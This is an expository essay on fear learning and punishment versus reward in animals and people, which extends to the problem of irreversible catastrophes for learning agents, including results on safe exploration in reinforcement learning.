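Seligman also applied the idea to human phobias, arguing that people are predisposed to fear things that threatened their ancestors. According to *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, he expected prepared associations to form faster, fade more slowly and be harder to talk people out of. Unlike an animal that avoids a danger from birth, one with such a predisposition still needs at least one bad experience to learn the fear, though perhaps only one.

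The thesis can easily become circular. If "prepared" only means "quickly learned", we explain nothing by saying that rats quickly learn to associate tastes with illness because they are prepared to. The thesis explains something only if it uses independent evidence, such as the dangers a species faced in the past, to predict which associations will be easy to learn. Seligman had hoped that researchers would look for such differences between species and habitats. Ten years later he considered the article a failure because others cited it often but did not change how they worked.

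### Snakes, spiders and electric shocks

The Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and his colleagues began testing the idea on people in the 1970s. In 2001 he and the American psychologist Susan Mineka extended it into a theory of a "fear module", an evolved system centred on the amygdala that specialises in threats our ancestors faced, such as snakes and spiders. Monkeys can learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys, but much of the evidence about people comes from experiments with pictures and mild electric shocks.

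*Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* describes the usual experiment. Volunteers look at pictures of snakes and spiders or of flowers and mushrooms. A shock follows some of the pictures but never the others. Electrodes measure the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating and so gives a rough index of fear. The researchers then stop the shocks and keep showing the pictures. If Seligman was right, the reaction to a snake previously paired with a shock should fade more slowly than the reaction to a flower previously paired with one.

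Between 1975 and 1981, Öhman's group repeatedly reported that learned fear of snakes and spiders fades more slowly than other learned fears. In 2018, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of this effect and found that only 10 of 27 tests were statistically significant. They concluded that the effect replicates poorly and suspected that journals had favoured the early positive results.

However, Del Giudice argues in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting significant results can be misleading, because most small studies will miss an effect that is real but small. He also rechecked the original papers. One study did not include the relevant test, and another seemed to him to have a positive result that the reviewers had counted as negative. After his corrections, 11 of 26 results were significant.

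He then looked at only the significant p-values. If there were no effect and no selective reporting, these values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, but if the effect is real, they should cluster near 0. They did cluster near 0, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain all of the positive results. The method ignores non-significant results, so unpublished studies do not distort it.

The effect seems to be small. Del Giudice measured it by adjusted partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in people's responses that the effect accounts for, leaving aside variation due to other factors in the experiment. His estimate was 0.035, or 3.5%, for all the studies, and 0.012, or 1.2%, without those from Öhman's group.

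Individual results vary widely. One 1977 experiment with 64 people gave a value of 0.431, which would be a very large effect. A set of six experiments from 1986, with 292 people in total, gave 0.001. A 1991 study of 163 people gave 0.054, so the effect does not always disappear in larger samples.

If the true value is 0.012, a study would need between 100 and 230 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, depending on how strongly each person's responses to the two kinds of trial are correlated. The median study had 54 people, which would have given it a 27% to 54% chance. On these figures, we should expect some studies to find the effect and others to miss it. Del Giudice thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias, but that it is too early to dismiss the theory. He called for at least one large study with the analysis fixed in advance.

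Even if such a study succeeded, it would support only part of Seligman's thesis. The tests in the review measured how slowly a fear fades, not how quickly people acquire it. There is much less evidence that people learn to fear snakes in fewer trials than flowers. The snake studies found no difference nearly as large as the one in rats, which learned after one trial with the right cue and not at all with the wrong one.

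### Baby faces and the rival explanation

Snakes might also have an advantage for a reason unrelated to ancestral threats. In *Enhanced Pavlovian aversive conditioning to positive emotional stimuli*, Stussi, Pourtois and Sander (2018) propose that people learn more persistently about anything that matters to them, good or bad. Snakes matter because they can kill you, but babies also matter, for different reasons, which leads to the odd prediction that people should hold on to a learned fear of a baby's face as stubbornly as a learned fear of an angry face.

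To test it, the researchers showed volunteers two angry faces, two baby faces and two neutral adult faces. One face of each kind came with a shock on five of its seven appearances, while the other never did. Each volunteer had called the strength of the shock uncomfortable but not painful. Then the shocks stopped, and each face appeared six more times. In a first experiment with 40 people and a repeat with 60, reactions to the angry and baby faces lasted longer than reactions to the neutral ones, but people did not learn about them any faster. A third experiment compared snakes, erotic pictures and coloured squares, and again reactions to the threatening and pleasant pictures lasted longer.

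*Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (Stussi, 2025) pooled these three experiments with a fourth that used happy faces, for a total of 247 people. Fear again faded more slowly for threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones. The data were about 20 times more likely if fear faded at the same rate for threatening and pleasant pictures than if it did not. The evidence that people learned to fear threatening pictures faster than neutral ones was inconclusive.

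The Rescorla–Wagner rule fits this pattern poorly because it uses the same rate for learning and unlearning, so a fear that fades slowly should also be slow to form. Stussi found that a version with separate rates fitted the data best. The rate for learning from a shock did not differ reliably between the kinds of picture, but the rate for learning from the absence of a shock was modestly lower for threatening pictures than for neutral ones, by about 0.07. If the expectation of a shock starts at 0.9 and the neutral rate is 0.30, six appearances without a shock would lower the expectation to 0.11 for a neutral picture and 0.19 for a threatening one.

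This sample is larger than those in most of the earlier studies, but it reuses the data that suggested the conclusion, so it is not the independent test that Del Giudice wanted. Only one of the four experiments included snakes, and none included spiders. Stussi also accepts that there could be two mechanisms, one for threats and one for pleasant things, that happen to have the same effect on the skin. Sensitisation is also a possible explanation, since people waiting for a shock may react more strongly to angry and baby faces anyway. Stussi and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation but could not rule it out.

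Relevance alone would not explain Garcia and Koelling's results with rats. If rats learned about taste more easily because food matters to them, they should have done so even when the punishment was a shock. Preparedness explains the results better, but the usual experiments on people cannot show whether it also explains how they learn about snakes, because the experiments vary the picture and keep the punishment the same. A crossed experiment could pair pictures of snakes and flowers with either a shock or a sum of money. If relevance is the cause, what people learn about snakes should last longer than what they learn about flowers in both cases, whereas on Seligman's view this should happen only with the shock.

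## Is punishment learned faster than reward?

Reviews disagree about whether animals learn faster from punishment than from reward. Most of the fast learning in these experiments followed illness or electric shock, which fits the view that psychologists sum up as "bad is stronger than good". *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, a simulation study of how learning rates might evolve, cites one review in which bad experiences lead to faster learning and longer memories than good ones. It also cites a review in which people and some animals give more weight to outcomes that are better than they expected.

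### Bees, crabs and rats

A rodent can learn to avoid something after a single shock. Miller and Domjan's rats avoided a light almost completely after it was paired with shock once. But Miller and Domjan did not test other rats with a single pairing of the light and food, so their result leaves open whether a reward would have worked just as fast.

Junca, Garnery and Sandoz (2019), in *Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees*, trained the same 226 bees with both reward and punishment. Each bee smelled an odour paired with sugar eight times on one day, and an odour paired with a burst of heat eight times on another. The share of bees that responded to the odour rose from 8% to 61% with sugar and from 15% to 46% with heat. By this measure, the bees learned more from the reward.

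Crabs also seem to learn quickly from food. Kaczer and Maldonado (2009), in *Contrasting Role of Octopamine in Appetitive and Aversive Learning in the Crab*, gave crabs one pellet of food in a plastic container. When the crabs returned to the container, they explored it more than crabs that had not eaten there, even after three days, the longest gap in the experiment. To teach crabs that the same container was dangerous, the researchers passed an opaque strip over their heads 15 times, three minutes apart.

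Neither result shows that animals learn better from reward than from punishment, because nobody knows how much sugar is equal to a given amount of heat. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a more salient outcome has a higher learning rate whether it is good or bad, so animals should learn faster from a large reward than from a mild punishment. The crabs were fed but only threatened, since the strip never touched them. Among the bees, those most sensitive to sugar learned best from sugar, and those most sensitive to heat learned best from heat. With weaker sugar or stronger heat, the result might have been different.

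Junca and colleagues also tested how the bees reacted to sugar and heat of increasing strength. Nearly all of them responded to the strongest sugar solution (95%) and to the highest temperature (96%). One outcome could still matter far more to the bees than the other, because response rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show. An average for the species may also hide differences between individual bees, because those that learned well from sugar tended to learn less well from heat.

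Another difficulty is that experimenters usually look for different signs of learning after punishment and reward. Laurent, Westbrook and Balleine (2022), in *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning*, trained rats with shock and with food to study how the two kinds of learning interact. They measured fear by checking every two seconds whether the rat was frozen in place, and expectation of food by counting how often it put its head into the food tray.

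| Animal | Punishment | Sign of learning | Reward | Sign of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Heat | Extends its sting | Sugar solution | Extends its proboscis, or tongue |
| Crab | Strip passing overhead | Freezes instead of fleeing | Food pellet | Explores more |
| Rat | Shock to the feet | Freezes | Food pellet | Visits the food tray more |

Researchers cannot convert seconds of freezing into visits to a food tray. A bee may also extend its proboscis more readily than its sting for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. And the rats had a head start with food, because Laurent and colleagues first gave them two sessions with the pellets to overcome their wariness of a new food.

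### The same choice after punishment and reward

A maze with two arms avoids the problem of different responses, because the animal chooses an arm whether it has learned from reward or punishment. Simões, Niven and Ott (2013), in *Phenotypic Transformation Affects Associative Learning in the Desert Locust*, used a maze with vanilla in one arm and lemon in the other. About 70% of untrained locusts chose vanilla. A day after a single trial that paired the smell of vanilla with food containing nicotine, only about a third did. To teach locusts to prefer lemon, the researchers used four trials with nutritious food, because locusts that live in crowds do not keep a one-trial food memory for 24 hours.

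This supports the claim that punishment is faster, but not for all locusts. Desert locusts can live alone or in swarms. Those that had lived alone and then spent a day in a crowd did not learn to avoid the vanilla, although they learned about food just as well as the others did. Solitary locusts avoid toxic plants, but newly crowded ones seek them out because eating the toxins makes the locusts distasteful to predators. A locust can therefore lose the ability to learn a food aversion just when the aversion would stop being useful.

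Fruit flies are the insects in which researchers have compared shock and sugar most thoroughly. Okray and Waddell (2025), in *Twists to Classical Conditioning of Adult Drosophila*, describe the standard procedure. About 100 flies smell one odour for a minute while they receive 12 shocks, and they smell another odour without shocks. They then choose between the two odours in a maze. (What fly researchers call a single trial is therefore a dozen harms in quick succession.)

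*Aversive Bimodal Associations Differently Impact Visual and Olfactory Memory Performance in Drosophila* (Thiagarajan, Eberl and colleagues, 2022) found that flies avoided an odour paired with shock as strongly after one trial as after four. With blue and green light instead of odours, one trial had no measurable effect and four were necessary. One trial was enough for a colour when it was presented with an odour during training, much as a distinctive taste helped Garcia's rats learn about a smell. The shock was the same throughout, so how quickly the flies learned depended on the cue as well as the shock.

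How long flies appear to remember shocks depends on how experimenters test them. The flies receive their shocks in a copper-lined tube but normally make their choice in clear plastic tubes. When tested this way a day later, the memory of one shock session is barely detectable, while one two-minute session with sugar produces a memory that lasts for days. But when another group of researchers let the flies choose between two copper-lined tubes, they could detect the memory of a single shock session for up to two weeks. In other flies that seemed to have forgotten the shocks, a little retraining restored the memory up to eight days later, although the same retraining had no measurable effect by itself.

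There may be another reason the usual test misses the memory. In *Differential conditioning produces merged long-term memory in Drosophila*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2021) found that after one trial, flies formed a long-term memory that made them avoid both the odour that came with shocks and the one that did not. A fly that avoids both odours has little reason to prefer either in a maze that offers only those two.

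Tests of sugar memory have a similar weakness. Flies that have eaten their fill after training show no memory of the odour paired with sugar until they are hungry again. A comparison using well-fed flies in a plastic maze would therefore underestimate memory of both reward and punishment, possibly by different amounts.

A fair experiment would first have to match the strengths of the reward and the punishment, for example by finding the amount of sugar for which a hungry fly will accept a given shock half the time. The experimenters could then pair one odour with that much sugar and another with that shock, and test each against an odour the flies had never smelled. This match would hold only for equally hungry flies.

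### Good and bad surprises in people

Reward and punishment are easier to compare using money, because an experimenter can make the gain and the loss equal and have people press the same buttons for both. Researchers usually fit a prediction-error rule with two learning rates, one for outcomes that are better than expected and one for outcomes that are worse. These rates don't quite compare reward with punishment, because avoiding an expected loss counts as better than expected and missing an expected gain counts as worse.

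Several experiments found that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. In *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, people searching for rewards updated their beliefs about their surroundings more readily after good news than after bad. Earlier experiments had found the same when people received information about their finances, intelligence or looks. *Sympathetic involvement in time-constrained sequential foraging* reports the same result from a repeat of the foraging task, in which people changed their behaviour more when a poor environment became rich than when a rich one became poor. Children aged 8 and 9 may learn less from bad outcomes than adolescents do. *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* gives this as the reason the children are more optimistic.

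Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, found the opposite and offered an explanation for part of the disagreement. In each of their two experiments, about 30 people chose repeatedly between two options that won or lost money with some probability. When the researchers assumed that everyone began with an expectation midway between the best and worst outcomes, the learning rates for good and bad surprises in the first experiment did not differ reliably. When they estimated each person's starting expectation from the choices, the rate for bad surprises was higher, whether people were playing for gains or to avoid losses. The second experiment, in which the probabilities drifted over time, gave the same result.

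A wrong assumption about people's starting expectations can make them seem to learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones. On a scale from 0 (no win) to 1 (a win), people in the first experiment began at about 0.17 on average. Suppose someone starts there and has a learning rate of 0.3 for both good and bad surprises. A win raises this person's expectation by 0.3 × 0.83, or about 0.25. A researcher who assumes a start of 0.5 will think the surprise was only 0.5 and will need a learning rate of 0.5 to explain the change. A failure to win lowers the expectation by 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.05, which the researcher will attribute to a learning rate of 0.1. The person then seems to learn five times as fast from good surprises, but only because the researcher assumed too high a starting expectation. In simulations with known learning rates, Ni and colleagues found errors in this direction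 whenever the true starting point was below the assumed one, and errors in the other direction when it was above.

The reverse mistake is possible with optimists. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, people with an optimistic temperament overestimated their chance of a reward when they knew little about it, but the difference disappeared as their uncertainty fell. Their optimism therefore affected their initial expectations rather than how they learned. Habit can also distort estimates of learning rates, because someone who tends to repeat their last choice whatever happened will look like someone who ignores bad outcomes. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* treats unequal learning rates and a tendency to repeat actions as rival explanations of the same behaviour.

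So it is not clear that people in general learn faster from bad surprises. Those who do will pay for it, because a learner with unequal rates never reaches the right answer. Suppose that an option pays 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, and that the learning rate is 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones. The expectation V stops drifting when the average upward and downward corrections are equal:

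0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.3 × V

This gives V = 0.25, half the option's true value, and more experience will not correct the error. Such a learner will turn down good gambles. Niv and colleagues reported in 2012 that people with a higher learning rate for bad surprises than for good ones tended to avoid risk.

### One illness in a thousand meals

An animal can give up a food after one illness even if it learns slowly. Suppose that each meal of the food has a value of 1 to the animal and that an illness has a value of −600. Eating the food is worthwhile on average as long as the risk of illness per meal is below 1 in 600.

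Suppose also that the animal initially puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. The more firmly it holds this estimate, the less one illness should change it. A Beta distribution can represent both the estimate and its firmness as a tally of illnesses and safe meals. Beta(1, 999) describes a belief as firm as one based on 1 illness and 999 safe meals. Each new meal adds one to either the illnesses or the safe meals, and the estimated risk is the number of illnesses divided by the total.

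At first, a meal is worth an average of 1 − 600/1,000, or 0.4, so the animal eats. If it then falls ill, the tally becomes 2 illnesses in 1,001 meals, a risk of about 1 in 500. The next meal is worth about −0.2, so the animal stops.

This is one-trial avoidance with a very low learning rate. The animal expected illness with a probability of 0.001 and became ill, so the prediction error was 0.999. Its estimate rose by only about 0.001, so its learning rate was about 0.001. An animal with a learning rate of 0.9 would now put the risk at about 90%, but it would also stop eating, so someone who recorded only whether the animals ate couldn't tell them apart.

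The animal would need 200 safe meals to bring the estimate back below 1 in 600, but it no longer eats the food. If those 200 meals had come before the illness, the tally would have been 2 illnesses in 1,201 meals, and the animal would have kept eating. Real animals also resist forming aversions to familiar foods, though a few safe meals can be enough to produce this resistance.

Animals also learn quickly from reward when the stakes are high. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by searching under a log and gains 600 from a rare find there. If it puts the chance of a find at 1 in 1,000, and holds that estimate just as firmly, it will not search. One accidental find would raise the estimate to about 1 in 500, and the animal would start searching. If the first experience was a fluke, the searching animal will give up after 200 fruitless searches, but the animal that fell ill will never eat the 200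 safe meals that would change its mind.

### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. The effect arises because learners return to options they overrate and discover their mistake, but avoid options they underrate and so never find out that they were wrong. Their paper *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) offers the effect as an alternative to the usual explanation that people and organisations avoid risk and resist change because they are cautious by character.

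This can happen even when the learner cuts back on something without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. The results are random with a true average of zero. If the first two average 1, the expected average after ten more is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the expected average after one more is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start has more effect on the final average.

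For normally distributed results, Denrell gives the expected final average as

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the results, k is the number of first tries, and h and l are the numbers of further tries after a good and a bad start. With k = 2, h = 10, l = 1 and σ = 1, this comes to −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. The bias disappears if h equals l, and it grows in proportion to σ, so it is worst where results vary most.

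This learner takes an average that weights good and bad results equally, so its pessimism comes from which results it collects. Even ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for how little they have seen, are partly affected. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average across learners, but that under standard assumptions more than half of these learners end up with estimates that are too low. He cites evidence that the effect helps explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who distrusts people gives them fewer chances to prove trustworthy.

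A low opinion that lasts is therefore weak evidence of a high learning rate for bad outcomes. Holding on to that opinion may not even be a mistake. In *Rationally Biased Learning*, De Lara (2017) imagines someone who must repeatedly choose between taking a detour and crossing long grass, where a snake may give a painful but not lethal bite. The walker doesn't know how likely a snake is and can find out only by crossing. De Lara shows that the best long-term strategy has at most two phases. The walker crosses until a bite makes the risk look too high, then takes the detour forever, because the detour provides no information that could change the decision.

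It can make sense for the walker to keep crossing the grass after a first bite. If he has many trips ahead, he has reason to take some risks that have no immediate benefit, because finding out that the grass is safe would save him many detours. The same is true of the animal with the suspect food. If it had more than about 500 meals still to come, it would do better on average to keep eating the food and stop only after a second illness. With fewer meals ahead, it should stop after the first.

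### Arguments from unequal costs

Several evolutionary arguments start from the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called one of these arguments the life–dinner principle. The rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit risks its life and the fox only its dinner. Selection should therefore act more strongly on the rabbit's ability to escape than on the fox's ability to catch it.

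The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse made a related argument about defences such as fear, vomiting and pain, which he compared to smoke detectors. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn the toast because one that never gave a false alarm might miss a fire. De Lara's snake example, adapted from the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle, illustrates this with numbers. If a safe crossing does no harm, a detour does 1 unit of harm and a bite does 100, the walker should take the detour whenever the risk of a bite is above 1 in 100. At a risk of 1 in 50, the walker should therefore take the detour, even though 49 out of 50 crossings would have been safe.

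These are good arguments for being easily alarmed, but they do not show that animals learn faster from punishment. Haselton and Nettle's walker already knows how likely a snake is. How harmful each mistake would be determines how much risk to accept, while the learning rate determines how quickly an estimate of that risk changes. An animal that accepts very little risk can stay away from a danger while learning about it slowly and accurately. If its learning rate were high, coincidences would distort its estimates.

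Punishment is also not always more harmful than a missed reward. A starving animal may die if it misses a meal, and eating may be worth a mild illness, so the same reasoning would favour fast learning about food. Dawkins and Krebs's principle also does not specify which trait selection will improve. A rabbit could escape more often with stronger legs, sharper hearing or an inborn fear of foxes. Faster learning would help it only after it had survived a chase.

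## Why no speed of learning protects against a fatal first encounter

What is true of the rabbit is true of any animal facing a danger that it can learn about only by meeting it. The argument has four steps:

1. What an animal does in an encounter depends on what it expects beforehand.
2. The learning rate changes an expectation only by correcting a prediction error, and there is no error to correct until the outcome has occurred.
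3. An outcome that kills the animal leaves nobody to use the correction.
4. So the learning rate makes no difference to the animal's chance of surviving its first encounter.

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the learning rate affects only the animal's expectation after a trial. During the first trial, the animal acts on its prior, the expectation it started with. The same is true under any learning rule, and even a perfect Bayesian has to act on its prior before it can update.

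Suppose an animal meets 20 kinds of hazard in its life, each with a 10% chance of killing it at first contact. The animal learns perfectly from one trial, so if it survives a hazard, it never touches that kind again. Its chance of surviving all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

A slow learner would do far worse. If it needed 22 contacts to learn to avoid each hazard, and the risk stayed at 10% each time, it would have to survive 440 contacts. The chance of that is less than one in a hundred billion billion. Fast learning therefore greatly improves the chance of survival, but cannot raise it above 12%.

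To do better, the animal needs fewer or safer first contacts, neither of which depends on how fast it learns. If it were born wary of ten of the hazards and never touched them, its chance of survival would rise to 35%. If it approached all 20 so carefully that each first contact had a 0.5% risk of death instead of 10%, its chance would be 90%.

### What a clean record is worth

To establish that something is safe by doing it repeatedly without harm, a learner needs an enormous number of trials if the catastrophe is rare. If each trial has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of n safe trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would make n safe trials less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred safe trials therefore rule out only risks above about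 3% per trial.

Suppose a hospital plans to use a machine 10,000 times and wants the total chance of a catastrophe to stay below 1%. Each use can then carry a risk of at most about one in a million. To show this with 95% confidence from a clean record alone, the hospital would need about 3 million safe trials, 300 times the number of planned uses. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, the machine would more likely than not cause a catastrophe within the first 7,000 trials. Even with 50% confidence as the standard, the hospital would still need about 700,000 safe trials.

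The hospital would need fewer trials if it already had good reason to think the machine was safe. If it were already as confident as 3 million safe trials would make it, it wouldn't need to test the machine at all. But that confidence would have to come from something other than trials, such as knowledge of how the machine works.

Survivors' own experience also misleads them about the risk of death, because however dangerous their lives have been, it includes no fatal harms. Out of 1,000 animals like the one above, about 120 would survive all 20 contacts with hazards. A survivor that estimated the risk from its own deaths per contact would put it at zero, when the true figure is 10%. The 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 15%, which at least allows for the true figure.

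In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) similarly asked why nuclear power, toxic chemicals and other risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. One possible answer was luck, which a clean record can't easily exclude. If a country had run reactors for a combined 1,000 years without a catastrophe, this would rule out only rates above 3 per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have a catastrophe about every three years.

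### Heaven or Hell

Computer scientists have reached the same conclusion about programs that learn by acting. Plaut and colleagues illustrate it with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent has no way to tell which is which.

Suppose an agent is in one of two worlds, which differ only in which of two actions leads to Heaven and which to Hell. The agent sees the same thing in both worlds until it acts, so if it always picks the same action first, it will end up in Hell in one of them. If it tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of Hell in either. No rule for the first choice can get the chance of Hell below 50% in both worlds. The agent learns everything about the problem from one action, which makes it an ideal one-trial learner, but by then it can't change where it is.

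Researchers avoid the problem by adding assumptions. Most assume that errors are recoverable or that resets are possible, but some assume that the agent knows in advance which actions are catastrophic, starts with a policy known to be safe, or can ask for help.

One form of the recoverability assumption is ergodicity, which in this field means that an agent can get from any state to any other by acting suitably. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an ergodic world contains no real danger. An algorithm designed for such a world can fail completely in one where some mistakes are permanent. Other simplifying assumptions are often harmless. For example, an algorithm designed for data whose errors follow a bell curve will usually do only slightly worse if they follow some other curve.

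The usual measure of success can hide such failures. Learning theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, the gap between the reward it collected and the reward a better policy would have collected. They typically want the average regret per step to shrink towards zero over time. Some versions compare the algorithm with the best policy from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell has zero regret, because no other action would now earn it more reward.

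Averaging is a problem too. Suppose that an agent's risk of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. Over 999 steps the average risk is only about 0.65% per step, and it would keep falling towards zero if the agent continued. But the chance of getting through all 999 steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1000 = 1/1000

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, multiply together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up rewards. They require the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach that of a mentor who can show it what to do.

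Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested what happens to learning programs when errors become harder to undo. In one simulation, a robot arm learned to move an object to a target on a table, and the researchers set the target closer and closer to the edge. If the object fell off, the arm could not reach it. Some programs had regular resets, while others had to carry on from wherever the object was.

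The agents with resets never ended a test run with the object out of reach. Those without resets ended 10% of runs that way when the target was furthest from the edge and 95% when it was closest. When the researchers added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the object left the table just as often, but the arm could always get it back.

The shelf result is close to true by definition, since an agent can't get permanently stuck where nothing is permanent. A simpler task is more informative. In it, agents had to steer past a trap too strong to escape. Shaik and Venkataraman tested several methods that other researchers had designed to avoid risks or recover from mistakes, and these fell in more often as the trap grew. One method, which plans with a learned model of its surroundings, eventually found a way past the trap at high speed, but it had fallen in while exploring.

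### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved a more general result about agents that explore enough to do well in any world. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from its current position in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This is a modest standard, because even an agent in an inescapable trap meets it.

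Their proof starts by showing that such an agent must keep trying every course of action for as long as it has the opportunity. Suppose it has tried one 50 times and never tries it again. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, a 51st try would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries.

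If a course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving k tries is at most 0.99ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. With probability 1, the agent is either eventually destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself.

Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome, being safe, incapacitation. Almost anyone able to act in the real world could find some way to destroy themselves. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a psychiatric hospital, where even a pen can be dangerous to a patient. Someone who had no way to destroy themselves would have lost a great deal of ordinary ability.

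The theorem relies on the No Heaven assumption, which is that the real world offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. An agent that found such a way could stop exploring and give up little reward. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that approach the best possible performance only on average over time.

The result is bleak but limited. It doesn't establish how soon the agent will meet with disaster, which could be too far in the future to matter to anyone. It also applies only to agents that don't rule out any computable world in advance. An agent with definite beliefs about which worlds are likely can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk.

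In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second action gives 1 from the first step and a 50% chance that it never will. At the start, trying it once is worthwhile, because this raises the agent's expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 per step, with later rewards counting for less. But if the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%. From then on, the agent does better to stick with the certain 0.5.

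Such an agent may miss something wonderful. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. Anyone who refuses a possibly fatal test has to accept that they may never know the answer. His refusal was reasonable because he already believed that people who jump off high places fall.

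### Hazards that give a warning

The first encounter often comes with some warning, although the argument so far has assumed that it doesn't. Elton's rodents, for example, learned from a small dose of poison to avoid a large one. When harm increases gradually with the dose, an animal can learn about a fatal encounter from a mild one, which is why people sometimes arrange mild lessons.

Close calls could also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Plaut and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a real-world agent finds out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was, although it may be able to detect some close calls. Suppose the hospital's machine has 100 close calls for every catastrophe. To keep the risk of catastrophe below one in a million, the hospital would have to show that close calls happen less than once in 10,000 uses. For that, 30,000 trials without a close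 call would be enough, instead of 3 million trials.

The weak point is the ratio of 100 to 1. The hospital can't work it out from its own records, because they contain no catastrophes. It has to estimate the ratio from similar machines that have failed or from an understanding of how this one could fail. If the worst failure has a different cause from the close calls, the hospital will learn nothing about it by counting close calls.

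Close calls can make a simple learner less careful. Suppose a driver skids on ice into the oncoming lane and hits nothing. If the outcome that matters is a crash, then λ is 0, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule lowers the driver's expectation of a crash on ice. The skid makes the driver more careful only if it is frightening enough to count as a bad outcome itself, or if the driver can imagine what would have happened if another car had been there.

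The other source of warning is similarity. Someone who has burned a hand on a stove doesn't have to touch a bonfire to learn that it burns. Plaut and colleagues include this in their 2024 model as an assumption called local generalisation. If an agent borrows the right action from a similar case, the loss in safety is at most L times the distance between the two cases, where L is a constant. In the example of the 20 hazards, an animal that generalised this way might learn about several of them from one bad experience, which would raise its chance of survival above 12%.

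How much this helps depends on L. If a small difference can turn a safe action into a fatal one, L must be very large, and the assumption guarantees nothing. Someone who has safely eaten a hundred wild mushrooms may be in more danger from a poisonous lookalike than someone who has never eaten a wild mushroom.

Pesticides in the United States are an example of a hazard with many warnings. Morone and Woodhouse recount that beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers started using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Orchardists doubted them at first. Entomologists then enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, experts were advising farmers to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so. The insecticide London Purple damaged the plants it was meant to protect, so manufacturers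 moved towards less destructive mixtures.

Injuries to people also served as warnings. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved a pesticide called leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it might cause nervous disorders. Workers at a Texas factory that made it then developed severe nervous disorders. After the press reported this, the agency withdrew its approval. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that trial and error worked better for pesticides than they had expected, and that most Americans were probably safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier.

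In these cases the damage appeared fairly soon and affected some bees, crops or workers before it could affect all of them. Other harms take much longer to appear. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to build up, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. People go on being exposed during the delay, and some of the damage may be impossible to undo. Polluted groundwater, for example, can take centuries to recover.

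A single accident at a nuclear reactor could do enormous damage at once. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a near miss of this kind. People living within fifty miles received, on average, less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. The accident exposed errors in the plant's management, maintenance, operation and design, all of which the industry could correct, but it did not show how likely a much worse accident was.

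### When everyone shares the first encounter

A group can still learn from a harm that kills one of its members. Suppose that 1,000 people each try a different unknown plant, and that each plant has a 10% chance of killing whoever eats it. About 100 people will die, but the group is in no danger of dying out, and the survivors will know which plants to avoid. If the group instead runs 20 trials that each have a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance that anyone survives is again 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

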